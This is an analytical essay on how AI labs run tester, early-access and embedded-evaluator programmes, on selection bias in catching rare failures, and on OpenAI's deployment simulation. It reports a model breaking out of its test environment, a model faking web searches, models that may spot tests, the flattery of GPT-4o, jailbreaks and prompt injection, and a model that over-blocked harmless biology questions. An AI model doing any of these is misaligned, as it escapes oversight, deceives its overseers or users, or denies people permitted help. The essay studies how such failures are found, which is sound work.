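Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because it feared that the model could help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while it built more precise classifiers. It chose to release the model and narrow the restrictions afterwards.

The revision came on August 7. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that staff rewrote the rules for which requests the classifier should catch, describing harmless uses in much more detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes, produced new training examples from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

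Outside experts clearly contributed to this, but Anthropic does not say who they were, how many there were or what they changed. They commented on the rules, which is different from using the model for their own work and reporting what it refused to do. Users' complaints since June may have mattered as much as the experts' comments. The 85% figure also does not show how many of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but it gives no rate.

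The change mostly helps people with questions about symptoms, laboratory results or coursework, and clinicians who want help with patients. Anthropic still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. It acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and plans to give vetted researchers separate access.

The broad block had also kept medical experts from finding Fable 5's own mistakes. At launch, a pharmacist who asked Fable 5 to turn a methotrexate prescription into a timetable would probably have received an answer from Opus 4.8, and any error would have been Opus 4.8's. When Fable 5 began answering such questions itself in August, it already had a very large number of users, some of whom would see its medical errors at the same time as the pharmacist.

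## How AI labs set up their tester programmes

AI companies set the terms on which outsiders test a model before its release. These terms determine which version testers see, how long they have, whom they can tell about a fault and whether the public hears about it.

Companies publish much more about their terms for evaluators than about their terms for early users. They want evaluators' conclusions to reassure the public, so they have to explain how free the evaluators were. They have little reason to publish a customer's early-access agreement.

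### Programmes that collect feedback

OpenAI has a pool of outside experts, the Red Teaming Network, whom it can ask to attack its models. In December 2024 it also invited safety and security researchers to apply for early access to its next models. Applicants could propose their own projects, but OpenAI encouraged them to demonstrate dangers that widely used models could not yet pose. An everyday fault such as the methotrexate error would have been a poor fit, because older models could make it too. OpenAI told applicants that the programme would not replace its formal testing or red teaming. It is unclear what the researchers found or whether their findings affected a launch.

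OpenAI gave nearly 200 partners early access to GPT-5.5, which it released in April 2026. These partners were probably closer to expert early users than red-teaming firms are, because they had their own work to try the model on. A group that large could also cover many more professions than a handful of red-teaming firms. But readers cannot tell from the number of partners how many reported a safety problem or what OpenAI did about it.

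Anthropic began a limited pilot of Claude for Chrome in August 2025. This browser extension lets the model click buttons and fill in forms for the user, which exposes it to prompt injection from any web page it reads. Anthropic already knew from its own tests that such attacks could work. The pilot added variety, because users visit websites that red teamers would not think to imitate. But users could not see hidden instructions, only that Claude had done something odd. It is unclear which new attacks, if any, they found. Anthropic's later pilot of Fable 5 is better documented publicly, since the company listed the users' complaints.

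Google uses the term "trusted tester" for people who mostly try out new features. In June 2026 it began taking applications for a Gemini App Trusted Tester programme. Android Authority's *Want Gemini features before everyone else?* describes a small, hand-picked group with access to unreleased features. Jetstream's *Applications Open* (2026) adds that Google wanted power users and that the programme includes closed beta tests. Power users, like the Windows 7 beta users, probably run into more failures than ordinary users.

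Google's early-access programme for Gemini for Home, its household assistant, is far larger. More than 3.5 million people opted in, and their feedback led to roughly 2,500 bug fixes, according to Particle.news' *Google Teases New Home Speaker After 3.5 Million Test Gemini for Home*. This is good evidence that a company can use early users' reports to fix problems on a large scale, at least for ordinary product faults, but it is unknown how many of the bugs could have hurt anyone.

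### Programmes that supply stronger models

Other programmes give selected users a more capable or less restricted model so that they can use it, and learning about the model's faults is at most a side benefit. Project Glasswing was mainly this kind of programme, as is OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which serves people who defend computer systems.

The equivalent for biologists is OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is open to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and how they plan to use the model. Admitted institutions get more detailed answers on subjects that have both beneficial and dangerous uses, though OpenAI still blocks help with weapons. OpenAI monitors the institutions for abuse but does not ask them to look for faults in the model.

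These programmes can make it harder to get feedback on refusals. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause a lot of trouble for some legitimate researchers. Once those researchers have the less restricted version, they no longer see the refusals that other biologists get, so they cannot report whether the refusals are getting better or worse.

The first release of Google's Gemini 4 Argon is harder to classify. Google withheld the model from the public on September 30, 2026, because of worries about safety, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Kanchwala (2026), in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, reports that cyber defenders got it first and that paying developers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan were to follow, with no date for a general launch. Giving the model to defenders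 first would let them repair their systems before attackers had it. But Google also wanted to be sure that Argon was robust enough before giving more people access, according to Schenck (2026) in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*. This suggests that Google was also learning from the first users.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced on October 13 that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could all use the model. Access had been restricted for 13 days, the same length as OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6. The timing alone is consistent with the defenders having found nothing serious, Google having fixed what they found, or Google having chosen the date in advance.

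### The terms compared

The table compares two early-access programmes with two arrangements for evaluators. "Unclear" marks terms without a clear public account.

| | OpenAI: early access for safety researchers | Google: first users of Argon | OpenAI: outside assessors before a release | Anthropic: METR's team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the testers | OpenAI, from applications | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic chose METR |
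| Expertise | Safety or security research | Cyber defence | Testing for severe risks | Assessing advanced models |
| Model and safeguards | Unreleased models; safeguards unclear | Unreleased Argon; safeguards unclear | Early versions, some without safeguards | Employee-like access to internal tools |
| Length of access | Unclear | Up to 13 days before general release | Usually one to four weeks | Ongoing, under Anthropic's pledge |
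| Pay | Unclear | Unclear | Offered to all; some decline | Unclear |
| Confidentiality | Unclear | Unclear | Non-disclosure agreement | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Reporting channel | Unclear | Unclear | Results go to OpenAI, which summarises some in system cards | Unclear |
| Right to publish | Unclear | Unclear | With OpenAI's written approval | Yes, after redactions |
| Power to delay a launch | None known | None known | None known | None known |

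The early-access columns are mostly blank on the points that matter most for safety. For example, a cyber defender who found that Argon gave dangerous advice would need to know whom to tell, and might want to know whether the contract allowed a public warning.

The assessors' terms are clearer because OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements. OpenAI treats everything an unreleased model writes as confidential, along with whatever the assessor discovers by using it. Some duties end after two years, but those that protect trade secrets do not. One excerpt also makes an exception for noncommercial research on the publicly available version. Under such a clause, an assessor who found a fault before release could describe it without approval only after reproducing it on the released model, when the warning would be too late to affect the launch.

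OpenAI never makes assessors' payment depend on their results, and it sometimes pays them in free use of its models. These terms make payment less likely to bias their findings, but an assessor who wants more work could still be reluctant to publish harsh conclusions.

### A few days or a few weeks

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, is the best public record of how much time evaluators have had for testing. To compile it, miclchen had Claude Opus 4.6 collect passages from system cards and evaluators' reports, then spot-checked them. The table gives some of the clearer examples.

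| Model | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2024 | Outside testing groups | "A number of weeks" |
| OpenAI o1-preview, 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
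| GPT-5.5, 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Many companies do not disclose how long testers have before release, so these examples may not be typical. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 business days for most kinds of severe risk and most evaluation methods. GPT-5 came closest to that figure, as METR received a first version of the model on July 10, 2025, 20 weekdays before its release on August 7, and spent three weeks testing. The private organisations that attacked GPT-5.6 in testing had longer, 36 days before its general release.

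The time an evaluator needs depends on the task. The UK institute needed only six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, because it had already built the tools and knew what success would look like. Designing a new experiment takes much longer. Apollo Research, a firm that studies whether models deceive their developers, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and a second two days later. The model launched on February 5. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. This is the clearest case here of a short testing window preventing a finding, and the finding would have concerned a danger that customers are very unlikely to notice.

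Early users don't have to design experiments, but they have to wait for relevant tasks to come up in their work. A hospital pharmacist might check hundreds of discharge prescriptions during a 13-day preview, while an accountant given the same preview in July would learn almost nothing about how the model handles year-end accounts.

An assessor with little time also needs to know which version will be released. OpenAI gave outside assessors both early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for launch, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). An assessor can then find a fault early and check later whether it is still there. Early users could do the same if a company let them repeat their own failed tasks on each new version, which would take them a few minutes.

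### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, several AI companies promised to let evaluators see much more than a nearly finished model. This followed an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that some of the worst risks come from how a company uses a model internally and from the company's procedures, which an evaluator cannot judge from the model alone. Models may also recognise when someone is testing them.

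The same argument applies even more strongly to early users. A bank that tries a model in June cannot find out what the model did inside the AI company in March, so even a very good preview programme would leave these failures for insiders and embedded evaluators to detect.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff had begun work with employee-like access. Six of them received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) points out in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can remove confidential information.

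The first results show how much that exception can cover. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what is missing, which is more than they learn from most system cards. They still have to trust METR's judgement, and METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

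OpenAI's promise was at first just as broad. On September 12, its chief executive, Sam Altman, offered evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations with narrower assignments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects the details:

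- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it.
- **METR** plans to search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research laboratory, is checking how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating.
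- **Goodfire** studies the internal workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work.

METR's assignment is the most relevant to whether outsiders find failures that insiders miss. METR will be able to read OpenAI's records of what its monitors flagged during the run. If METR publishes a list of failures missing from those records, that will be close to a direct comparison of what outsiders and insiders found, which system cards have not provided.

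Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI pays for computing but not for Transluce's time, and it must approve each member of the team. Transluce can request more access and will report publicly what OpenAI refused. Transluce controls the text of its report, though OpenAI can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access.

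### What critics say about the embedded assessors

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assignments in OpenAI's programme are very narrow and that only two of the organisations seem free to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks conversations with staff are essential because they "help you find your blind spots". If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

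An employee who tested the GPT-4o update and felt uneasy about it would have been the sort of person an outside assessor such as Apollo needs to meet. That tester might hesitate to approach Apollo if OpenAI would hear about it. Apollo can publish what it learns from such a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

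Tomek Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise". Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face incident, until OpenAI fired him and two other safety researchers in October. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms do not meet Altman's commitment. The critics are right that the published terms fall short of what Altman promised. When Transluce and Apollo report what they asked for and did not get, it should become clearer whether the narrower access will hide anything important.

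Gyges (2026) criticises Anthropic's arrangement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the people it assesses, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR had disclosed those ties itself, and it shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar relationships would have to decline the audit.

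Anthropic's other partnership has a sharper financial conflict of interest. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic chose Accenture partly because the firm knows how businesses use AI, which could bring some of what early users know into a formal evaluation. But Constantin reports that Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, so it depends on the product it will assess. Anthropic wrote that the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds.

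### How a finding reaches a launch decision

No tester in these programmes is known to have the power to stop a launch. Testers have to persuade someone who does, and the cases suggest which programme terms make them more likely to succeed.

The most obvious difference between the two cases is timing. The private organisations that attacked GPT-5.6 started early enough for OpenAI to act on their findings before launch, whereas Amazon's finding about Fable 5 came when the model was already public, so Anthropic had to repair or withdraw it. But the cases also differed in who was involved and how alarmed the government was.

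A tester also needs a contact who can act on the report, and Deepa Gupta had none. Transluce has a named contact at OpenAI, can take disagreements to executives, and can go directly to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI. The committee will also receive the unredacted report. Few preview customers would need a route to the board, but a pharmacist would benefit from having a named contact.

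Requiring labs to respond to feedback also seems to help. Outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing how OpenAI had estimated the worst that a malicious user could do with its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify. OpenAI changed its method in response and published replies to the assessors' recommendations. These replies are better evidence of influence than a general statement that feedback shaped a product, because readers can match a recommendation to a change. But the assessors were commenting on a test, which is easier to change than a model that is about to launch.

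The right to publish works less directly. The company already knows the finding, but the prospect of publication makes it harder to ignore. Anthropic reversed its hidden restriction on Fable 5 a day after researchers publicly criticised it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to give companies time to fix problems before publishing. This delay is reasonable for a jailbreak, which criminals could copy, but harder to justify for a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, where early publicity would have helped users without helping attackers.

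Even with good terms, the decision may rest on rules that leave the company free to decide as it likes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" about pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Most also scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified. The study measured written promises rather than conduct, and some companies have since revised their policies. Still, a company whose policy covers only cyberattacks and weapons has no obvious rule for handling a pharmacist's report about methotrexate.

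The evidence for all of this comes from a few cases that became public because something went wrong or because a company chose to describe them. Nobody has directly compared the terms labs offer testers. OpenAI could do so with little effort in its next preview by giving half the partners a named engineer to call and the other half an ordinary feedback form, then counting how many reports from each group its staff reproduced before launch.

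The US government is the only outsider in these cases that clearly held back a model. It intervened over GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, both times on cybersecurity, where officials had their own reasons to act. An early user who reports that a model gives bad medical advice has no comparable outside support.

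## Who is missing from early groups, and how rare a failure they can detect

A named contact and the right to publish help only if a tester encounters the failure. That depends on whom the company invites and what they use the model for, and whether the company hears about the failure depends on what testers feel free to say. A company could miss the methotrexate error because it invited no pharmacists, because the one it invited only used the model to write emails, or because that pharmacist found the error but kept quiet for fear of losing access.

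These three filters can produce selection bias, the error that arises when the people studied differ from the people the conclusion is about. This does little harm if a fault affects everyone equally, but if the fault affects only people the preview left out, the company can double its testing and still not find it.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a failure occurs in a fraction p of conversations. The chance that it occurs in none of n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 1,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 63% chance of including the failure, and the company needs about 3,000 conversations to reach 95%.

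The formula also gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, so after n conversations without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. After 10,000 such conversations, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 failures a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations.

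These figures assume that the test conversations resemble the public's. An invented example shows what happens when they don't. A failure affects only people who take a weekly medicine, and it occurs in 1 in 1,000 of their conversations. These people account for 5% of the public's conversations. The company collects 10,000 test conversations.

| Source of the 10,000 conversations | Share from the affected group | Failures expected | Chance of at least one |
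|---|---|---|---|
| Representative sample of the public | 5% | 0.5 | 39% |
| Testers who rarely belong to the group | 0.1% | 0.01 | 1% |
| Half from the group, half from everyone else | 50% | 5 | 99% |
| The affected group only | 100% | 10 | Over 99.9% |

Choosing experts can therefore help or harm. A preview for security engineers might have only a 1% chance of including this failure, far lower than with randomly chosen testers. If the testers were pharmacists handling such patients' prescriptions, the failure would almost certainly be in the company's records, but the preview could miss a fault that affects accountants.

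A company that suspects a particular group is at risk can take half its conversations from that group. To estimate the rate for the whole public, it would weight the group's results at 5%, much as Microsoft reweighted its Windows beta machines. Its estimate for everyone else would be less precise, because it would have only half as many of their conversations. If the company has no idea who is at risk, a representative sample is a reasonable choice, but the sample would need about 60,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of including this failure.

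The table's figures also hold only if everyone who sees the failure recognises and reports it. If only one ordinary user in ten would do so, the representative sample's chance of producing a report falls from 39% to about 5%. If eight in ten pharmacists would, the pharmacist group's chance stays above 99.9%. This is a second advantage of experts, although the evaluator effect means that even competent people will notice different faults.

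Conversations with the same person are not independent, so a company that relies on the number of conversations can become overconfident. Suppose the failure depends on how a person writes. One in 1,000 members of the affected group triggers it every time, and no one else does. The overall rate is the same as before, but 10,000 conversations from 100 randomly chosen people now give only 100 independent chances to see the failure. The probability of seeing it drops from 39% to 0.5%, and would be only about 10% even if all 100 people belonged to the affected group. For failures like this, a company learns more by adding people than by collecting more conversations from each person.

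### A year of volunteers for AI Overviews

Google tested its AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes for some searches, on a much larger scale than any of the previews of AI models described so far. The first users were volunteers who signed up through Search Labs, Google's programme for experimental features. Search Engine Land reports that Google had been testing the summaries for a year. By the time *Generative AI in Search* (Reid, 2024) announced the US launch on May 14, 2024, people had used them billions of times in the experiment.

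Hundreds of millions of people gained access that week, and some soon shared absurd answers. One suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Another, to the question "How many rocks should I eat?", drew on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website.

The trial was large enough to include very rare failures. In a billion independent uses, a failure that occurs once in 7 million would appear about 140 times. So either the volunteers' searches differed from the public's, or the volunteers saw similar answers and nobody acted on them, or the product changed before launch.

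*AI Overviews*, Google's explanation after the launch, supports the first possibility. Google had tested the feature with red-teaming, samples of typical searches and a share of live traffic, but had not prepared for so many new kinds of search. Practically nobody had asked about eating rocks before screenshots of the answer spread. Some people also seemed to be typing nonsense to provoke mistakes, and many of the screenshots were fake. Volunteers who sign up for a new feature probably want it to work and have less reason than the public to try to embarrass Google.

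This explanation is less convincing for the glue advice, since keeping cheese on a pizza is an ordinary cooking problem. A volunteer may have received similar advice, laughed and not reported it. The launch also used a new version of Google's Gemini model customised for search, so some volunteers may have tried an earlier system that behaved differently. Google has not said whether anyone in Search Labs reported such answers.

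After the launch, Google made more than a dozen changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions and less use of satire and forum posts. It found content that broke its policies, such as harmful or obscene material, on fewer than one in 7 million unique searches that produced a summary. That rate excludes answers that were wrong but broke no policy, so it doesn't measure how common the mistakes were.

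### The users who missed GPT-4o

OpenAI's release of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 shows what can happen when the early users are experts in one kind of work. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was one of five developers OpenAI invited to its headquarters to be filmed trying the model. He then had about two weeks to use it in his own work, and on launch day he called it "my new favorite model".

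Other early reviewers were also pleased but mentioned faults, according to Platformer's *GPT-5 is alive*. Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, found that GPT-5 sometimes made things up about a photographed page of a novel unless he told it to think longer. Another developer still preferred a competitor's coding tool.

The public's biggest complaint was that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on the same day, without notice. Some people lost a tool they had built their work around, and others felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI does not seem to have expected this reaction. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) recounts that OpenAI staff asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

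Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o over nine days. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One creative professional called it a business partner and said that losing it without notice was a huge blow. These percentages describe people who joined a protest, so they don't show how common attachment or dependence was among ChatGPT users. The posts came from only 381 accounts, about four posts each, so these observations are not independent either. The attachment was not limited to English speakers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning over losing a "friend of my heart".

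The early reviewers were poorly placed to warn OpenAI about removing GPT-4o. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, Willison (2025) wrote that he mainly used ChatGPT for research, coding and experiments, and would not know how to test emotional nuance. The removal of the old models also surprised him, so OpenAI had apparently not told him about it. Reviewers who tried GPT-5 could still go back to GPT-4o, so their testing could not show them what it was like to lose it. OpenAI could have found out by withdrawing GPT-4o from a small random group of users for a week and asking them how they were getting on.

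The reviewers were also used to different models than the public was. Before GPT-5, 7% of Plus subscribers and fewer than 1% of free users used a reasoning model on a given day, according to figures from Sam Altman that Willison quotes. Most people were comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4o, while developers were more likely to compare it with the strongest coding models.

Whether the withdrawal was a safety failure is debatable. OpenAI had said a few days earlier that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependence, so some users may have been better off without it. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, pointed out that a chatbot should be careful with advice about someone's life, but that a person who already relies on that advice could be hurt by losing it suddenly. Many of the people most at risk from GPT-4o's flattery were probably also among those most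 distressed by its removal. A group of developers would include few of them, so it could not tell OpenAI much about either danger.

OpenAI responded quickly. Altman promised on August 8 to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers, and by August 12 all paying users could choose it. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that he later called the sudden removal of models people depended on a mistake. OpenAI (2026) wrote that users' comments directly shaped the personality and creative abilities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. These responses are good evidence that the company acts on complaints about personality, though it learned of them only after launching to hundreds of millions of people.

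By January 2026, only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. When OpenAI announced that it would permanently withdraw the model on February 13, this time with two weeks' notice, users protested again, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). Even if invitations had been random, a preview for 200 users would have had only about an 18% chance of including at least one of these GPT-4o users. Yet if ChatGPT still had the 700 million weekly users it had in August 2025, 0.1% would be 700,000 people.

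### What the Sora artists felt free to say

Testers who find a problem may not feel able to talk about it. In November 2024, some of the artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, let the public use it without OpenAI's permission. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, reports that they were protesting against what they considered exploitation. About three hours later, OpenAI ended access for all the artists in the programme.

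In an open letter, *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, the protesters wrote that OpenAI had promised to make them early testers, red teamers and creative partners, but was using them for publicity. They said hundreds of artists were testing and giving feedback without pay, while a competition would select a few to have their films screened. According to Quartz, they also complained that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. TheWrap's *OpenAI's Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers* also reports the accusation that testers could share only positive feedback.

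OpenAI rejected these accusations. The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) reports that OpenAI said taking part was voluntary, nobody had to give feedback, and artists only had to use Sora responsibly and keep confidential details private. A spokesperson said the artists had helped OpenAI decide which features and safeguards to work on first. About 300 people had access, according to C21Media, but it is unclear how many supported the protest.

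The dispute was mainly about what artists could say in public. An artist who could not post a disturbing video could presumably still send it to OpenAI, so the protest does not show that the company was not getting private warnings. But an artist who hoped to win a screening had a reason to be agreeable in private too.

OpenAI's reply raises a different problem. If testers don't have to give feedback, the company cannot tell whether a silent tester found nothing, found something and didn't report it, or never opened the program. In the formula for detecting failures, n should include only uses in which a tester would have reported a failure, not all 300 testers' uses. A company could fix much of this by asking every tester, including those who found nothing, a short question each week about what had gone wrong.

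Early access does not always silence people. Willison had signed a non-disclosure agreement to see GPT-5, and OpenAI had paid him for his time during filming. He disclosed both, and wrote about the anger over GPT-4o the day after the launch. Shipper criticised GPT-5 on launch day. The reviewers did not mention emotional attachment because they did not use the model that way, and there is no sign that they were afraid to bring it up. A written promise that criticism will not affect future access might make testers more candid, but it would not have helped a group of programmers notice that people would miss GPT-4o.

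### Replaying old conversations

A company can avoid choosing testers by using conversations its customers have already had. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this, using a method it calls deployment simulation. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes details that identify the users, and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The unreleased model writes the next reply. Automated graders count known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit searches for new kinds. After launch, OpenAI makes the same measurements on real conversations with the released model to see how accurate its forecast was.

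For *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median error in its forecasts of misbehaviour rates was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times greater.

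The forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied a lot in quality. The table shows some of them, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of misbehaviour | Previous model's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

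The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser while acting as if it had searched for something. OpenAI expected 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. OpenAI attributes most of its largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. It suspects the main cause was that it generated the simulated replies through a different system from the one that serves users, a problem it has since corrected.

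Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation's average score was no better than that of a simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like the model before it. The simulation was more useful when behaviour changed, which is what a company most needs to know about before a launch. Among the 11 kinds whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it came closer than the simple forecast for eight. It also predicted the direction of such changes correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts.

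OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as registered in advance, but the team registered only the first version before the release. It then improved the simulation and replaced those forecasts about six weeks later. Nobody on the team had looked at the real results by then, so the revised forecasts were still a fair test, but OpenAI could not have used them to decide on the launch.

The simulation's advantage over traditional tests is that models rarely recognise it as a test. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all of the traditional tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test is therefore less likely to mislead OpenAI in the simulation.

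OpenAI has since used the method on GPT-5.6 Sol and predicted about the same amount of prohibited content as from GPT-5.5, with more sexual content and fewer bad answers about mental health. The median error of 1.2 in the OpenAI system card comes from comparing a simulation of GPT-5.5 with the real GPT-5.5, so it measures how realistic the simulation was, not how well OpenAI predicted Sol's behaviour. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 either, because it had since changed the simulation too much.

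### What a replay leaves out

Deployment simulation has its own selection bias. In the ChatGPT study, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, software that connects directly to OpenAI's models, temporary chats, and every conversation with an attached file. The sample would therefore miss a hospital pharmacist who uses an Enterprise account or a patient who uploads a photograph of a prescription. Many expert early users probably work in these ways, so a preview could cover some of the use that the simulation misses.

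The simulation also has to detect a failure when one occurs. Its audit for new problems covered misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the user, and would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. However, this result comes from looking back at an old launch and concerns a single, fairly common fault. A mistake about methotrexate need not involve any deception, and an automated grader might miss it for the same reason the model made it.

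Even hundreds of thousands of conversations are too few to detect very rare failures. OpenAI searched about 700,000 real replies for new kinds of misbehaviour after GPT-5.4 launched. By the rule of 3/n, finding none would put the rate below about 1 in 230,000. But OpenAI assumed that its audit would reliably notice a new fault only if it appeared at least ten times, and it allowed for as many as ten different new faults. These assumptions raised the lowest rate it could rule out to about 1 in 35,000. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. OpenAI therefore still considers red teaming necessary for rare, severe dangers.

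A more basic limitation is that the conversations contain few new uses, because they come from people who asked for things they thought an older model could do. If a new model can manage a company's accounts for a week, few of the old conversations will include that request. An early user with an advanced need might try it on the first day, which is perhaps the best argument for including lead users in a preview.

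The simulation is also limited for long interactions, because it produces only one reply and does not show how the user would respond or what the model would say next. Some of the old conversations are long, but the older model wrote its side of them, so they would not show a new model gradually encouraging a user's delusion over several weeks. Platformer describes one man's 300-hour conversation with ChatGPT, during which he came to believe that he had discovered a formula that could take down the internet. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated more than one turn, but those preliminary experiments measured how often the model misbehaves rather than what happens to the user.

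In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue that tests of single answers cannot measure such longer-term effects, and that evaluators should watch people use AI in real settings. This limitation cannot explain the poor forecast for emotional reliance, because the simulation and the later check both graded individual replies.

Outside researchers can use a weaker version of the method to roughly check a company's forecast without relying on its choice of testers. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from people who agreed to share their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's private data. WildChat's users chose to take part in 2023 and 2024, so they differ from today's public in who they are and what they ask.

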